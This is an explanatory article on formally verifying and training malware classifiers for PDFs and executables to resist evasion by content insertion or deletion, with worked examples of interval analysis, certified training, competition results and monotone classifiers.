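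The attack also seems to have been weak. Under property E, which allows insertions everywhere, it left 94.7% of the malware detected. The true share can't be higher than 84.6%, because the region for E includes every vector that B allows. The attack under E therefore missed evasive vectors that it had found under B. It adds one path at a time and never reverses a choice, so in /Pages it examines at most 1,195 of the 2^1,195 possibilities. The result for the ordinary network is not in doubt, because the attack under property B succeeded on every file and the ERA was also 0.

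### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results. In the networks considered here, it then applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

ReLU(z) = z if z is positive, and 0 otherwise

The next layer takes these results as inputs, and the last layer combines the results it receives into a score. The PDF networks of Chen and colleagues have 3,514 inputs and two layers of 200 neurons, which gives them roughly 740,000 weights.

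Two neurons are enough to show how a verifier works. Suppose an insertion can add two paths to a malicious file, x2 and x3, and everything else in the file stays as it is and contributes a constant 0.5 to the score. The network computes

h1 = ReLU(x2 + x3)

h2 = ReLU(x2 + 0.5·x3)

score = 0.5 + h1 − h2

and calls the file malicious if the score is above 0. With only two paths, one can simply try all four combinations. The score is 0.5 if x3 is absent and 1.0 if it is present, whatever happens to x2, so no insertion evades this network. The verifier has to reach the same conclusion without listing the combinations. It lets x2 and x3 take any value from 0 to 1. No file has half a path, but including such values in the box does no harm to soundness.

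The simplest method is interval analysis, which keeps only the lowest and highest possible value at each step. Here x2 + x3 lies between 0 and 2, and x2 + 0.5·x3 lies between 0 and 1.5. Neither can be negative, so ReLU changes nothing. To find the lowest score, interval analysis combines the lowest h1 with the highest h2:

lowest score = 0.5 + 0 − 1.5 = −1.0

The highest score is 0.5 + 2 − 0 = 2.5. The range from −1.0 to 2.5 is sound, but it does not rule out a negative score. A score of −1.0 is actually impossible, because it would need both paths to be absent (h1 = 0) and both to be present (h2 = 1.5). The calculation misses this because it keeps only the lowest and highest values of each neuron, and so loses the fact that both neurons depend on the same paths.

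Symbolic interval analysis avoids this by keeping the formulas. Since neither sum can be negative, the score is

0.5 + (x2 + x3) − (x2 + 0.5·x3) = 0.5 + 0.5·x3

The verifier puts in the limits for x3 only after the two copies of x2 cancel. The score lies between 0.5 and 1.0, so the property holds.

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method in a tool called ReluVal. As *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains, ReluVal works through the network layer by layer and keeps two formulas for each neuron, a lower bound and an upper bound on its value. Both are written in terms of the original inputs, so terms containing the same input can still cancel several layers later. In the two-neuron network the two formulas are the same, because every step so far has been exact.

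### Neurons that may or may not switch off

The calculation gets harder when a neuron's sum can be positive for some vectors in the box and negative for others. Add a third neuron that lowers the score:

h3 = ReLU(x2 − 0.5)

score = 0.5 + h1 − h2 − 0.8·h3

The sum x2 − 0.5 ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. h3 is 0 when x2 is at most 0.5 and x2 − 0.5 when x2 is larger, so no single straight line matches it exactly. The verifier can replace h3 with a straight line that lies on or above it across this range. Since h3 is 0 at x2 = 0 and 0.5 at x2 = 1, the line through those two points is 0.5·x2.

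Because h3 counts against the malicious verdict, using too large a value for it can only make the computed score too low. The result is therefore still sound:

score ≥ 0.5 + 0.5·x3 − 0.8·(0.5·x2) = 0.5 + 0.5·x3 − 0.4·x2

The right-hand side is lowest when x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, where it equals 0.1. That is above 0, so the verifier has proved the property again.

The same step works for any undecided neuron. If its sum z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

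u·z ÷ (u − l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l) ÷ (u − l)

The verifier uses the upper line for neurons that lower the score and the lower line for neurons that raise it. In a network with several layers, a neuron can do both through different paths, so the verifier needs both lines. Chen and colleagues use such a pair of linear bounds in their symbolic interval analysis.

### When a proof fails but no attack exists

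Plain intervals failed on the two-neuron network although no insertion could evade it. Symbolic intervals can fail in the same way, because each straight line adds some error. Add one more neuron:

h4 = ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1)

score = 0.5 + h1 − h2 − 0.8·h3 − 0.3·h4

The sum in h4 ranges from −1 to 1, so the line above it is 0.5·(x2 + x3). With both lines in place, the bound becomes

score ≥ 0.5 + 0.35·x3 − 0.55·x2

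At x2 = 1 and x3 = 0 this is −0.05, so the proof fails. But the line gives h4 a value of 0.5 at that point, when its actual value is 0. The true score there is 0.1, the lowest anywhere in the box, so the network withstands every insertion. The verifier's approximation is too imprecise to prove it.

A verifier can return three results: the property holds, the property fails for a specific vector, or the answer is unknown. In *Case Study*, Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024) used a verifier called NNV on malware classifiers. NNV first tries 500 random vectors from the region, and if the classifier gets any of them wrong, the property fails. Otherwise NNV computes a rough bound. If that doesn't prove the property, NNV computes a more precise bound, which takes longer. If that doesn't prove it either, the result is "unknown".

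Running a second verifier, nnenum, on the same networks showed how much the choice of tool can matter. The networks classified Windows programs from 2,381 features, and the property allowed every feature to move up or down by a small percentage of its range. On a network with 16 hidden neurons and a limit of 0.1%, NNV proved the property for 27 of 100 test files and nnenum proved it for 34. If both tools are sound, at least seven files were robust although NNV could not prove it. On a network with no hidden neurons, and so no ReLU to approximate, the two tools gave identical figures at every setting.

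The choice of region mattered far more than the choice of tool. When Robinette and colleagues let only counts and continuous measurements vary, the share proved robust at 0.1% rose to between 96% and 100%. They had already noted that part of the original region made no sense, because a yes-or-no feature cannot change by 0.1%. Even a proof over the smaller region gives little assurance against added content, because an attacker who adds a section to a program can change a count by far more than 0.1% of its range.

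A VRA counts every unknown result as a failure, so the retrained PDF network's VRA of 0 could reflect a vulnerable network, an imprecise analysis, or both. A more precise verifier or a stronger attack would narrow the gap, but neither would tighten the box itself.

### Exact methods

An exact, or complete, verifier always reaches a yes or no answer about the box if it has enough time. Branch and bound is one way to build such a verifier. It splits a problem into smaller ones when the verifier can't settle it. In the four-neuron network, for example, the verifier can consider two cases for h4.

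If x2 + x3 is at most 1, then h4 is exactly 0. The bound goes back to 0.5 + 0.5·x3 − 0.4·x2, which is at least 0.1. If x2 + x3 is at least 1, then h4 is exactly x2 + x3 − 1, and the bound is

score ≥ 0.5 + 0.5·x3 − 0.4·x2 − 0.3·(x2 + x3 − 1) = 0.8 + 0.2·x3 − 0.7·x2

This is also at least 0.1. The two cases cover the whole box, so a single split is enough to prove the property after the first attempt failed.

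In a larger network, either case may need another split. With 400 neurons, as in the PDF networks, the worst case is 2^400 combinations. Most proofs need far fewer, because many neurons stay on or off throughout the box and the verifier stops dividing a case once the bound is good enough. The number also depends heavily on which neuron the verifier splits first.

The verifier can also split the ranges of the inputs, as ReluVal does. This suits networks with few inputs, such as an aircraft collision-avoidance system with five. It is much less promising for a box with 1,195 free features, because halving the range of one path leaves the other 1,194 unchanged. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs for small problems and neurons for larger networks.

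Mixed-integer programming gives the same kind of answer by handing the problem to a general optimisation program, called a solver. Each undecided neuron gets a switch a, which must be 0 or 1. If its sum z lies between l and u, these four conditions describe its output h exactly:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

The constraints force h to equal z when a = 1 and to be 0 when a = 0. The solver then looks for the lowest score that satisfies the conditions for all neurons. If that score is above the threshold, the property holds, and otherwise the solver has found a vector that breaks it. The solver can also require every feature to be 0 or 1, which removes the half-present paths from the box. Chen and colleagues' white-box attack on decision trees used mixed-integer programming to find the fewest feature changes that would evade the classifier.

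Exact methods are slower. In 2018, Wang and colleagues found ReluVal on average 200 times faster than the solver-based tools of the time. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adds that interval methods are easier to spread across many processors. But SAIL (2020), a research group at Imperial College London, reported that its solver-based tool and its interval tool were both among the best on several sets of problems in the first international competition for neural network verifiers.

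### Where verifiers stood in 2025 and 2026

In the annual competition, VNN-COMP, researchers submit sets of networks and properties, and each tool has to prove or disprove every property within a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tools have converged on one design. They use graphics processors to calculate linear bounds like those in the worked example, and use branch and bound where the bounds are too loose. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts the lines to tighten the bounds, and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

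These tools are also becoming easier to get. MATLAB, a widely used package for engineering calculations, has had an interface to α,β-CROWN since release R2026a. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* demonstrates the interface on the collision-avoidance networks. The seventh VNN-COMP was scheduled for July 2026 in Lisbon.

The 2025 competition included MalBeWare, a set of 150 malware classification problems. Its networks have between 102,000 and 1.5 million weights and about 4,000 inputs. Six tools produced results on it.

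| Verifier | Properties proved | Properties disproved | Share of the 150 solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 131 | 19 | 100% |
| NeuralSAT | 127 | 19 | 97.3% |
| PyRAT | 121 | 18 | 92.7% |
| nnenum | 125 | 12 | 91.3% |
| CORA | 88 | 9 | 64.7% |
| NNV | 49 | 4 | 35.3% |

A PDF network with 740,000 weights and 3,514 inputs falls within this range, so its size alone would not have stopped an exact verifier in 2025. An insertion box adds difficulty because it lets hundreds of features vary over their whole range, and wider boxes leave more neurons undecided. Kaulen and colleagues do not describe the MalBeWare properties, but the number of inputs is close to the 4,096 pixels of a 64-by-64 image, the format Robinette and colleagues used to turn program bytes into pictures. The properties may therefore concern small changes in pixel values and have little to do with added content.

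Experiments with such pictures give an idea of how verification time grows with the width of the box. Robinette and colleagues used networks that sort malware into 25 families. On the largest network, NNV took an average of 85 seconds per image when each pixel could change by up to 1 on a scale of 255, and 710 seconds when it could change by up to 3. The average for nnenum rose only from 39 to 43 seconds.

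The number of boxes is another obstacle. Competition rules allow six hours for a set of problems, an average of 144 seconds for each MalBeWare problem. At that rate, one machine would need about eight months to check all 143,472 boxes for property B on the PDF test set. It is therefore more practical to use an exact verifier only on the boxes that a quick symbolic analysis can't settle. Detectors that read whole programs byte by byte have many more inputs, and some of the guarantees for them come from randomized smoothing, which classifies a file by a vote over many altered copies of it.

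A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. The competition includes problems in which every property is false but counterexamples are hard to find, so a tool that reports a proof there probably has a bug. After allowing for small rounding errors, Kaulen and colleagues counted 20 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for CORA, 19 for NNV, 17 for NeuralSAT, 2 for PyRAT and none for α,β-CROWN. SobolBox, another entrant, had 437. It samples points in the box and refines the most extreme ones, and according to its description, its positive answers are "high-confidence but unsound".

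Rounding makes some of these cases hard to judge. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and the organisers found vectors that broke a property on one machine but not on another. If a detector's proved minimum score is only just above the threshold, the score on a customer's computer could fall below it. Developers can allow for this by requiring the proved minimum to exceed the threshold by more than the largest rounding error they expect.

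## How is a detector trained to pass the check, and at what price?

The ordinary PDF network of Chen and colleagues fails property B, robustness to insertion in one branch, on every malicious test file. A verifier can detect this failure but can't fix it. To pass, the network needs different weights, which its developers can find only by making robustness part of the training.

### Minimising the worst case

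Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that is small when the verdict is right by a wide margin and large when it is wrong. For a malicious file with score s and a threshold of zero, the usual loss is

L = ln(1 + e^(−s))

A score of 3 gives a loss of 0.05, a score of 0 gives 0.69, and a score of −3 gives 3.05. Ordinary training looks for the weights that minimise the total over all training files:

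minimise, over the weights, the sum of L(x)

Robust training replaces the loss on each malicious file with the highest loss anywhere in the region R(x) around it:

minimise, over the weights, the sum of [the maximum of L(x′) for x′ in R(x)]

The training objective is a min-max problem. The inner problem is to find the altered version of a file that gives the network the highest loss, and the outer problem is to find weights that minimize that loss. Solving the inner problem exactly is as hard as exact verification, and training would have to repeat this for every file after each weight update. There are two practical ways to approximate the solution.

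Adversarial retraining runs an attack and uses the loss on the worst version the attack finds. Verified training instead uses the loss at the lowest score that a sound analysis can't rule out. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that the attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss and the analysis gives an upper bound.

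The network with four hidden neurons from the earlier verification example shows the difference. An attacker can add path x2, path x3, or both to a malicious file that scores 0.5.

| Method | Lowest score found | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No insertion | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Attack that always adds both paths | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| True worst case, adding x2 alone | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Symbolic intervals | −0.05 | 0.72 |
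| Plain intervals | −1.7 | 1.87 |

Training with the attack in the second row reduces the loss only for the case where both paths are present. Adding x2 alone could become more damaging while the measured loss keeps falling. Training on either interval bound avoids this because the true loss cannot exceed the bound. Once the bound falls below 0.69, the lowest possible score is above zero and the property holds for that training file.

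Training can lower the bound by making the network harder to fool or by making it easier to analyse, for instance by shrinking the weights of neurons that the analysis handles badly. Both changes restrict what the network can learn, which is one reason verified training often reduces accuracy. Adversarial retraining usually preserves more accuracy, but the resulting networks are hard to verify.

### Training on boxes

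Chen and colleagues add the two kinds of loss together with equal weight:

total loss = L(x) + the maximum of L(x′) for x′ in R(x)

The training objective keeps the ordinary loss because earlier research had found that training for robustness alone makes a network worse on unaltered files. Its second term is the upper bound from symbolic interval analysis. Since every region surrounds a malicious file, benign files contribute only their ordinary loss.

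Chen and colleagues train each network for 20 passes through the training data, updating its weights after every mini-batch of 50 examples. To train one network for several properties, they mix the mini-batches at random. The network for properties A and B, for example, alternates between mini-batches for ordinary accuracy, for deletions and for insertions.

Training time depends heavily on the number of boxes. The 6,867 malicious training files produce 6,867 boxes for property E, 30,655 for A, 62,445 for C, and 288,414 each for B and D. On one desktop computer with a consumer graphics card, training took 6 minutes for E and more than an hour and a half for B. Training the ordinary network took less than a minute.

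Chen and colleagues also used a simple form of adversarial retraining, in which they deleted one or two whole branches from the malware or inserted one or 41 whole branches. The training data therefore contained only extreme versions of each edit, much like the attack in the table that always adds both paths.

### What the proofs cover

The next table gives the false positive rate, the training time and the VRA for each property. "Robust" marks verified training, and the letters stand for the properties used in training. Training time is in minutes, and all other figures are percentages.

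| Classifier | FPR | Minutes | A: delete in 1 branch | B: insert in 1 | C: delete in 2 | D: insert in 41 | E: insert in all 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07 | <1 | 90.25 | 0 | 49.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrained A+B | 0.15 | 7 | 98.51 | 0 | 87.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble A+B | 0.26 | 2 | 97.22 | 99.97 | 7.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble D | 0.07 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust A | 0.33 | 11 | 99.77 | 0 | 89.43 | 0 | 0 |
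| Robust B | 0.59 | 102 | 46.43 | 99.77 | 1.26 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust C | 1.04 | 25 | 99.94 | 0 | 99.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust D | 2.30 | 104 | 18.00 | 92.21 | 9.84 | 99.91 | 99.91 |
| Robust E | 1.93 | 6 | 62.68 | 91.86 | 6.12 | 99.21 | 99.21 |
| Robust A+B | 0.56 | 84 | 99.68 | 91.86 | 85.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust A+B+E | 1.89 | 84 | 99.03 | 99.00 | 58.58 | 88.96 | 88.99 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the Robust A+B network. Its accuracy on unaltered files is 99.74%, compared with 99.95% for the ordinary network. The average VRA of 92.27% in their abstract is the mean of its results for A, B and C. The result for insertion is 91.86%. The paper's conclusion gives 99.68% and 85.28% as the results for insertion and deletion, but both figures are for deletion.

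That average leaves out properties D and E, where the VRA of Robust A+B is 0. The zeros reflect a real weakness, because a white-box attack limited to these properties also succeeded on every test file. The network can withstand almost any insertion in one branch, but insertions spread over many branches always evade detection, at least on feature vectors.

The network retrained for A and B has no proof for B, but it detected 84.6% of the malware under a white-box attack limited to B. The network retrained for B alone detected only 9.57% under the attack, and the one retrained for D detected none. The network retrained for D was trained on malware with 41 complete branches added, which gave it no protection against an attack that adds a few well-chosen paths.

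The two ensembles are designed to get their robustness from how they reach a verdict. Ensemble A+B removes one branch at a time from a file, runs a neural network on each reduced version, and calls the file malicious if any version is classified as malicious. If an attacker adds a new branch, the version without that branch is identical to the original malware. The argument is weaker when the attacker enlarges an existing branch, because removing it also removes its original content, and the network has to recognise the malware without it. Chen and colleagues based the 99.97% for property B on the ensemble's design and its detection rate on unaltered malware, without running the symbolic analysis, so this figure deserves less confidence than the VRA of Robust B.

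Ensemble D classifies each branch separately and labels the file malicious if it classifies any branch as malicious. It was designed to resist an attacker who can insert content in 41 of the 42 branches and so must leave one untouched. This fails because the attacker can leave a harmless branch untouched and hide the suspicious one among benign content. Ensemble D has an accuracy of 99.95%, but its verified robust accuracy (VRA) is 0 for all five properties, including the one it was designed for.

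### Why insertion and deletion training conflict

The ordinary network resists most deletions in one branch without special training. Robust B, trained only for insertions, has about half the ordinary network's VRA for property A, and Robust D has a fifth.

Much of the loss in VRA here comes from attacks that succeed, though an imprecise analysis can also lower VRA. A white-box attack limited to property A evaded Robust B on about half of the test malware, and Robust D and Robust E on about a third. The same attack evaded the ordinary network on only 1.5%.

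Chen and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between training tasks in general. A more specific explanation, which their experiments do not test, is that the two properties favour different kinds of evidence. Suppose a detector uses only two features. Let m be 1 if a file has a script that runs when the file is opened, and b be 1 if it has metadata. The malware has m = 1 and b = 0. The table shows three possible detectors and their scores, where a positive score means the file is classified as malicious.

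| Detector | Original malware | Script deleted | Metadata inserted | Both edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 2·b | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2·m − 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 + m − b | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The detector in the first row flags a file as malware if its metadata is missing. No deletion can defeat it, since the malware has no metadata to delete, but one insertion can. The detector in the second row looks for the script, so insertions have no effect, but one deletion defeats it. An ordinary network that relies mainly on what malware lacks would resist deletions and fail on insertions, as the PDF network does. Training it to resist insertions would make it rely more on what the malware contains, which an attacker can delete.

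The detector in the third row withstands either edit alone, like a network trained for A and B. But it also flags every benign file that has both a script and metadata, and every one that has neither. No choice of weights can avoid this with only these two features, because the properties require the detector to classify those vectors as malicious. Real networks have 3,514 features, so they can satisfy both properties with far fewer false alarms.

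### A smaller region with a lower VRA

Robust D, like Robust E, has a lower VRA for B than for a larger region that contains it, with 92.21% for B and 99.91% for D.

This is probably because the analysis was less precise on B's boxes, even though they are smaller. Real evasions can't be the cause, because a proof for D also covers B. The white-box attack on B succeeded on only 0.06% of the test malware.

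This can happen with the straight lines that symbolic interval analysis uses for undecided neurons. Suppose a network's score depends on one such neuron with the sum z:

score = 0.1 + ReLU(z) − 0.25·z

In a large box, let z range from −3 to 1. The lower line for ReLU has the slope 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.25, so

score ≥ 0.1 + 0.25·z − 0.25·z = 0.1

and the property holds. In a smaller box, let z range from −1 to 1. The slope is now 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5, so

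score ≥ 0.1 + 0.5·z − 0.25·z = 0.1 + 0.25·z

At z = −1 this bound is −0.15, so the proof fails even though the true minimum is 0.1 in both boxes. Only the line for the large box happened to cancel the other term. Training for D favours weights that give good bounds on D's boxes, but it does not reward good bounds on B's.

This is an inference from the method and the published figures, and another detail suggests it may be incomplete. Robust E and Robust A+B have the same VRA for B, 91.86%, so the proof failed on 278 of the 3,416 files for each network. That may be a coincidence, or the proof may have failed on the same files both times, perhaps because of how the program built the boxes for those files.

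Robust A+B has no proof for a larger insertion property to rely on, so its true share for B lies between 91.86% and the 99.97% that survived the white-box attack. An exact verifier could narrow this range by checking at most 42 boxes for each of the 278 files, or 11,676 in total, instead of all 143,472.

### The price in false alarms

Verified training hardly affected the detection of unaltered malware. The ordinary network and Robust A+B both caught 99.97% of it, so almost all of the lost accuracy came from false alarms.

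Suppose a mail provider scans a million PDFs, of which 1,000 are malicious and 999,000 are benign. The next table shows about how many of the benign PDFs each network would flag.

| Network | Benign test files flagged, out of 2,698 | FPR | False alarms per million files | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.07% | 700 | 59% |
| Robust A+B | 15 | 0.56% | 5,600 | 15% |
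| Robust A+B+E | 51 | 1.89% | 18,900 | 5% |

Robust A+B raises the FPR by half a percentage point, which means eight times as many false alarms. About one in seven flagged files would be a real attack. With Robust A+B+E it would be one in twenty, about the same as with monotone classifiers, whose FPR was also just under 2%.

These estimates are rough because they are based on so few errors. Two errors in 2,698 files are consistent with a true rate of about 0.01% to 0.27%, and 15 errors with a rate of about 0.3% to 0.9%. For Robust A+B, that is 3,100 to 9,200 false alarms per million files. These ranges also assume that the benign files in the Contagio collection resemble the provider's traffic.

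The provider could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the proofs hold only for the threshold used in the verification. With a higher threshold, some files that passed the check would no longer pass, so the provider would have to recompute the VRA.

The FPR generally rises with the size of the region, from 0.33% for deletions in one branch to 1.04% for deletions in two, and from 0.59% for insertions in one branch to about 2% for insertions in nearly all branches. This fits the two-feature example, since a larger region contains more vectors that benign files might share.

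### How bad was earlier retraining?

Chen and colleagues contrast their false positive rate of 0.56% with rates of 85% and 67% that they attribute to earlier adversarial retraining. The original sources support a smaller difference.

The 85% comes from Evans (2017), *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the slides of a talk by a co-author of EvadeML. His group ran EvadeML against Hidost, added the evasive files to the training data as malware, and repeated the process. After one round, the false positive rate was 78% on a set labelled "Genome" (apparently the benign files from which EvadeML had copied its material) and 30% on the benign files from Contagio. After two rounds, it was 85% and 53%.

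All of these rates would make the detector useless. The evasive files contained large pieces of benign documents, so a detector that learned to call the files malicious probably also learned to treat those pieces as signs of malware. This would explain the pattern, because the documents that supplied the pieces would be misclassified most often. An earlier talk, *Classifiers Under Attack* (Evans, 2017), supports this explanation. It reports an FPR of 7% and an evasion rate of 11% when the group also added every benign file available to the attacker to the training data. An FPR of 7% is still far too high for a mail scanner, but it is much lower than 85%.

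The 67% is the attack's success rate after retraining, not a false positive rate. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) tested an attack that could add up to 20 features to a malicious Android app. Before retraining, the attack evaded one of the networks on 73% of the malware that the network had previously caught. After retraining on 100 altered apps, it still succeeded on 67%, and with 250 altered apps the rate rose to 79%. These experiments show that a small amount of retraining gave little protection, but they give no evidence of a flood of false alarms.

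The networks that Chen and colleagues retrained themselves make a fairer comparison, since they share data, features and architecture. Adversarial retraining for properties A and B raised the FPR from 0.07% to 0.15%, or four false alarms in the test set. Verified training for the same properties raised it to 0.56%, or 15 false alarms, so getting a proof for insertions meant 11 more false alarms. The result also shows that adversarial retraining doesn't have to raise the FPR much, provided the altered files stay within a limited region.

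### Certified training since 2020

Image researchers usually call this approach certified training, and they have made most of the progress on it since 2020. Their work suggests several ways the PDF networks might have had a better trade-off.

Surprisingly, image networks trained with plain intervals consistently end up better, even though plain intervals are much looser than symbolic ones, as the table with the four-neuron network shows. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations. Tighter methods can make the loss jump when the weights change slightly, which makes the loss harder to minimise. Training with plain intervals also changes the network until those intervals fit it well. Chen and colleagues trained with symbolic intervals, so plain intervals, which take less computation, might have worked as well or better, though it is an open question whether this holds for PDF features.

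Newer methods also mix the bounds from attacks and from analysis. MTL-IBP, for instance, uses

loss = α · (loss from interval analysis) + (1 − α) · (loss from an attack)

where α is a number from 0 to 1. SABR, another recent method, runs an attack and then analyses only a small box around the worst point that the attack found. The resulting number may be lower than the true worst-case loss, so it is no longer a sound bound during training. The final guarantee doesn't suffer, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

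AD-CERT, a method from Melis and colleagues, first trains a teacher network adversarially. A new network then learns to give the same answers on attacked images as the teacher gives on the unaltered ones, while a second part of the loss keeps the interval bounds tight. In a direct comparison, AD-CERT's certified accuracy was up to 5.4 percentage points higher than that of a method that copies the teacher's internal features.

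Such comparisons depend heavily on how much effort goes into tuning each method's settings. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned old and new methods with the same procedure and plotted how much ordinary accuracy each one lost at every level of proved robustness. Older methods did much better than their reputation suggested. One gained nearly 6 percentage points of ordinary accuracy over its best published result, partly because training moved gradually from the ordinary loss to the verified loss.

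Kaulen and colleagues also give a reason to distrust many published figures. Researchers commonly choose their settings based on results on the test data, and every method did worse when Kaulen's team chose settings on separate data.

By this standard, Chen and colleagues measured only one point on the curve for each set of properties, because they always gave the two losses equal weight. A network trained with slightly less weight on the robust loss might have kept most of its VRA with half the false alarms, or it might have lost its verified robustness altogether. Without the rest of the curve, we can't tell whether the 0.56% false alarm rate is unavoidable or a result of that one setting.

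The image results offer only limited hope for large insertions. Kaulen and colleagues found clear gains when each pixel could change by up to 1 or 2 on a scale of 255. At 8 out of 255, progress had nearly stalled, and methods from several years earlier were still competitive. Insertion boxes are far wider because they let features move across their whole range. But most features stay fixed when the attacker can use only one branch, while every pixel in an image can change at once. Kaulen and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other kinds of change.

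Robust training also limits the choice of model. Interval methods need a loss term designed for them, and until recently they worked for only a few kinds of neural network (*Position*, 2025). Chen and colleagues chose a neural network for the PDF detector partly because the random forests common in this field were hard to train robustly without losing accuracy.

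## Can a detector be built so that added content never helps?

Verified training teaches a network to resist insertions into its training malware, and a verifier then has to check every new file separately. Another approach is to choose a type of model in which a higher feature value can never lower the malice score, for any file. Such a classifier is monotone. If s is the score, and x and x′ are two feature vectors, then

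if x ≤ x′ in every feature, then s(x) ≤ s(x′)

The proof that insertions can't evade a monotone classifier is short. Let x be the vector of a malicious file that the classifier detects, so s(x) is above the threshold t. Let x′ be the file's vector after an insertion.

1. Insertion can only raise features, so x ≤ x′.
2. The classifier is monotone, so s(x′) ≥ s(x) > t, and the verdict is still malicious.

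The proof holds however much the attacker adds, and it covers counts as well as yes-or-no features. But it assumes that an insertion never lowers a feature's value, and whether that is true depends on the features, not the classifier. Ratios break this assumption. For example, PDFrate's number of pages relative to document size falls when someone adds content but no pages. Even a Hidost feature can fall if a new reference moves an existing object to a shorter path.

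Monotonicity also prevents the classifier from using any evidence that a file is benign. The two-clue detector, with its score of 3·J − 0.4·B, is not monotone because benign-looking paths lower the score. A monotone version can't give B a negative weight, so it might use 3·J − 1 instead. No amount of metadata would then hide a script that runs on opening, but every benign document with such a script would cause a false alarm. In general, if a benign file has all the features of a malicious one, a monotone classifier must score the benign file at least as high, so it must either miss the malware or flag the benign file.

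### What monotone detectors have cost

The simplest way to make a neural network monotone is to forbid negative weights. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) does this by setting any negative weight to zero after each training update. In a model that adds up weighted features, no feature can then count as evidence that a file is benign. The benign training files only influence how much malicious evidence the model needs to flag a file.

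They applied this to MalConv, which reads a program's raw bytes, and to a model that checks which six-byte sequences occur in a file. The attacker knew everything about the models and added an unused section to each malicious program. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Accuracy | Unaltered malware detected | Malware that evaded after additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1 | 97.2 | 95.4 |
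| MalConv, no negative weights | 89.4 | 88.8 | 0.6 |
| Byte sequences | 95.5 | 98.7 | 100 |
| Byte sequences, no negative weights | 91.1 | 88.5 | 0 |

The remaining 0.6% is an example of an addition that lowers a feature. MalConv pads every file to the same length with a special value. Malicious training files were shorter on average, so the network had learned to treat padding as weak evidence of malware. Adding a new section replaced some of the padding and lowered the score. Random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones. Fleshman and colleagues suggest making the padding value contribute nothing to the score.

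Making the models monotone raised the share of unaltered malware they missed from 2.8% to 11.2% for MalConv and from 1.3% to 11.5% for the byte-sequence model. False alarms changed little but were already very common. The published figures imply a false positive rate of roughly 7% to 10% for all four models. The researchers note that they lacked the training data of a commercial antivirus company.

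In 2018, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues built a monotone detector for executables using gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. According to Chen and colleagues, the data contained over 1.1 million binaries, and the detector had a detection rate of 62% in a temporal test, which uses files newer than the training data. Monotonicity lowered this rate by 13%. Without the constraint, the rate was about 75% if the 13% means percentage points, or about 71% if it is a relative drop.

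The same method did much better in the PDF study by Chen and colleagues, which used the small Contagio collection. They trained four monotone classifiers with different numbers of trees. The table gives percentages, and the last three columns show verified robust accuracy (VRA).

| Trees | FPR | Insertion in any or all branches | Deletion in one branch | Deletion in two branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
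| 10 | 1.89 | 98.91 | 5.74 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.78 | 99.04 | 7.67 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1.78 | 99.06 | 8.78 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1.78 | 99.06 | 8.78 | 0 |

The insertion figures are slightly too low because Chen and colleagues used each classifier's accuracy on all test files, including benign ones. The two-line proof covers every malicious file that the classifier detects, so the verified robust accuracy should equal the detection rate on malware. The published accuracy and false positive rate imply a detection rate of 99.5% to 99.7%.

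Deletions are also easy to check. The vector with every feature at its minimum always has the lowest score in a box, so the researchers only had to delete each whole branch and look at the verdict. This check is exact, so the low deletion figures can't be due to imprecise analysis.

Monotone classifiers score low on robustness to deletion because they can only flag a file for content it has, not for content it lacks. If someone deletes /OpenAction from the example PDF, only /Type, /Pages and /Pages/Kids remain. A monotone classifier that still flagged this file would have to flag every PDF with those three paths, which includes most ordinary documents. A neural network can instead flag the file because its page count is missing. Many of the failures may therefore involve files that the deletion made harmless, although an attacker can sometimes move the exploit elsewhere instead of deleting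 it.

The network trained for property E (insertion in all branches) did about as well as the monotone classifiers on false alarms and insertions, and far better on deletions in one branch. The monotone classifiers have the advantage that their insertion guarantee extends beyond the test files.

### Guarantees for files that nobody has seen yet

The five PDF properties are local, because each concerns one file and its altered versions. A global property covers every possible input:

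- Local: for this x, every x′ in R(x) gets the verdict "malicious".
- Global: for every x and every x′ ≥ x, s(x′) ≥ s(x).

A local result predicts how a classifier will treat new files only if they resemble the test files. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, argue that this is a poor assumption in security, because malware changes over time. Attackers may also look for new malware that violates the property. For example, the PDF networks passed their checks on malware from 2013 or earlier, but those checks don't prove anything about exploits written later.

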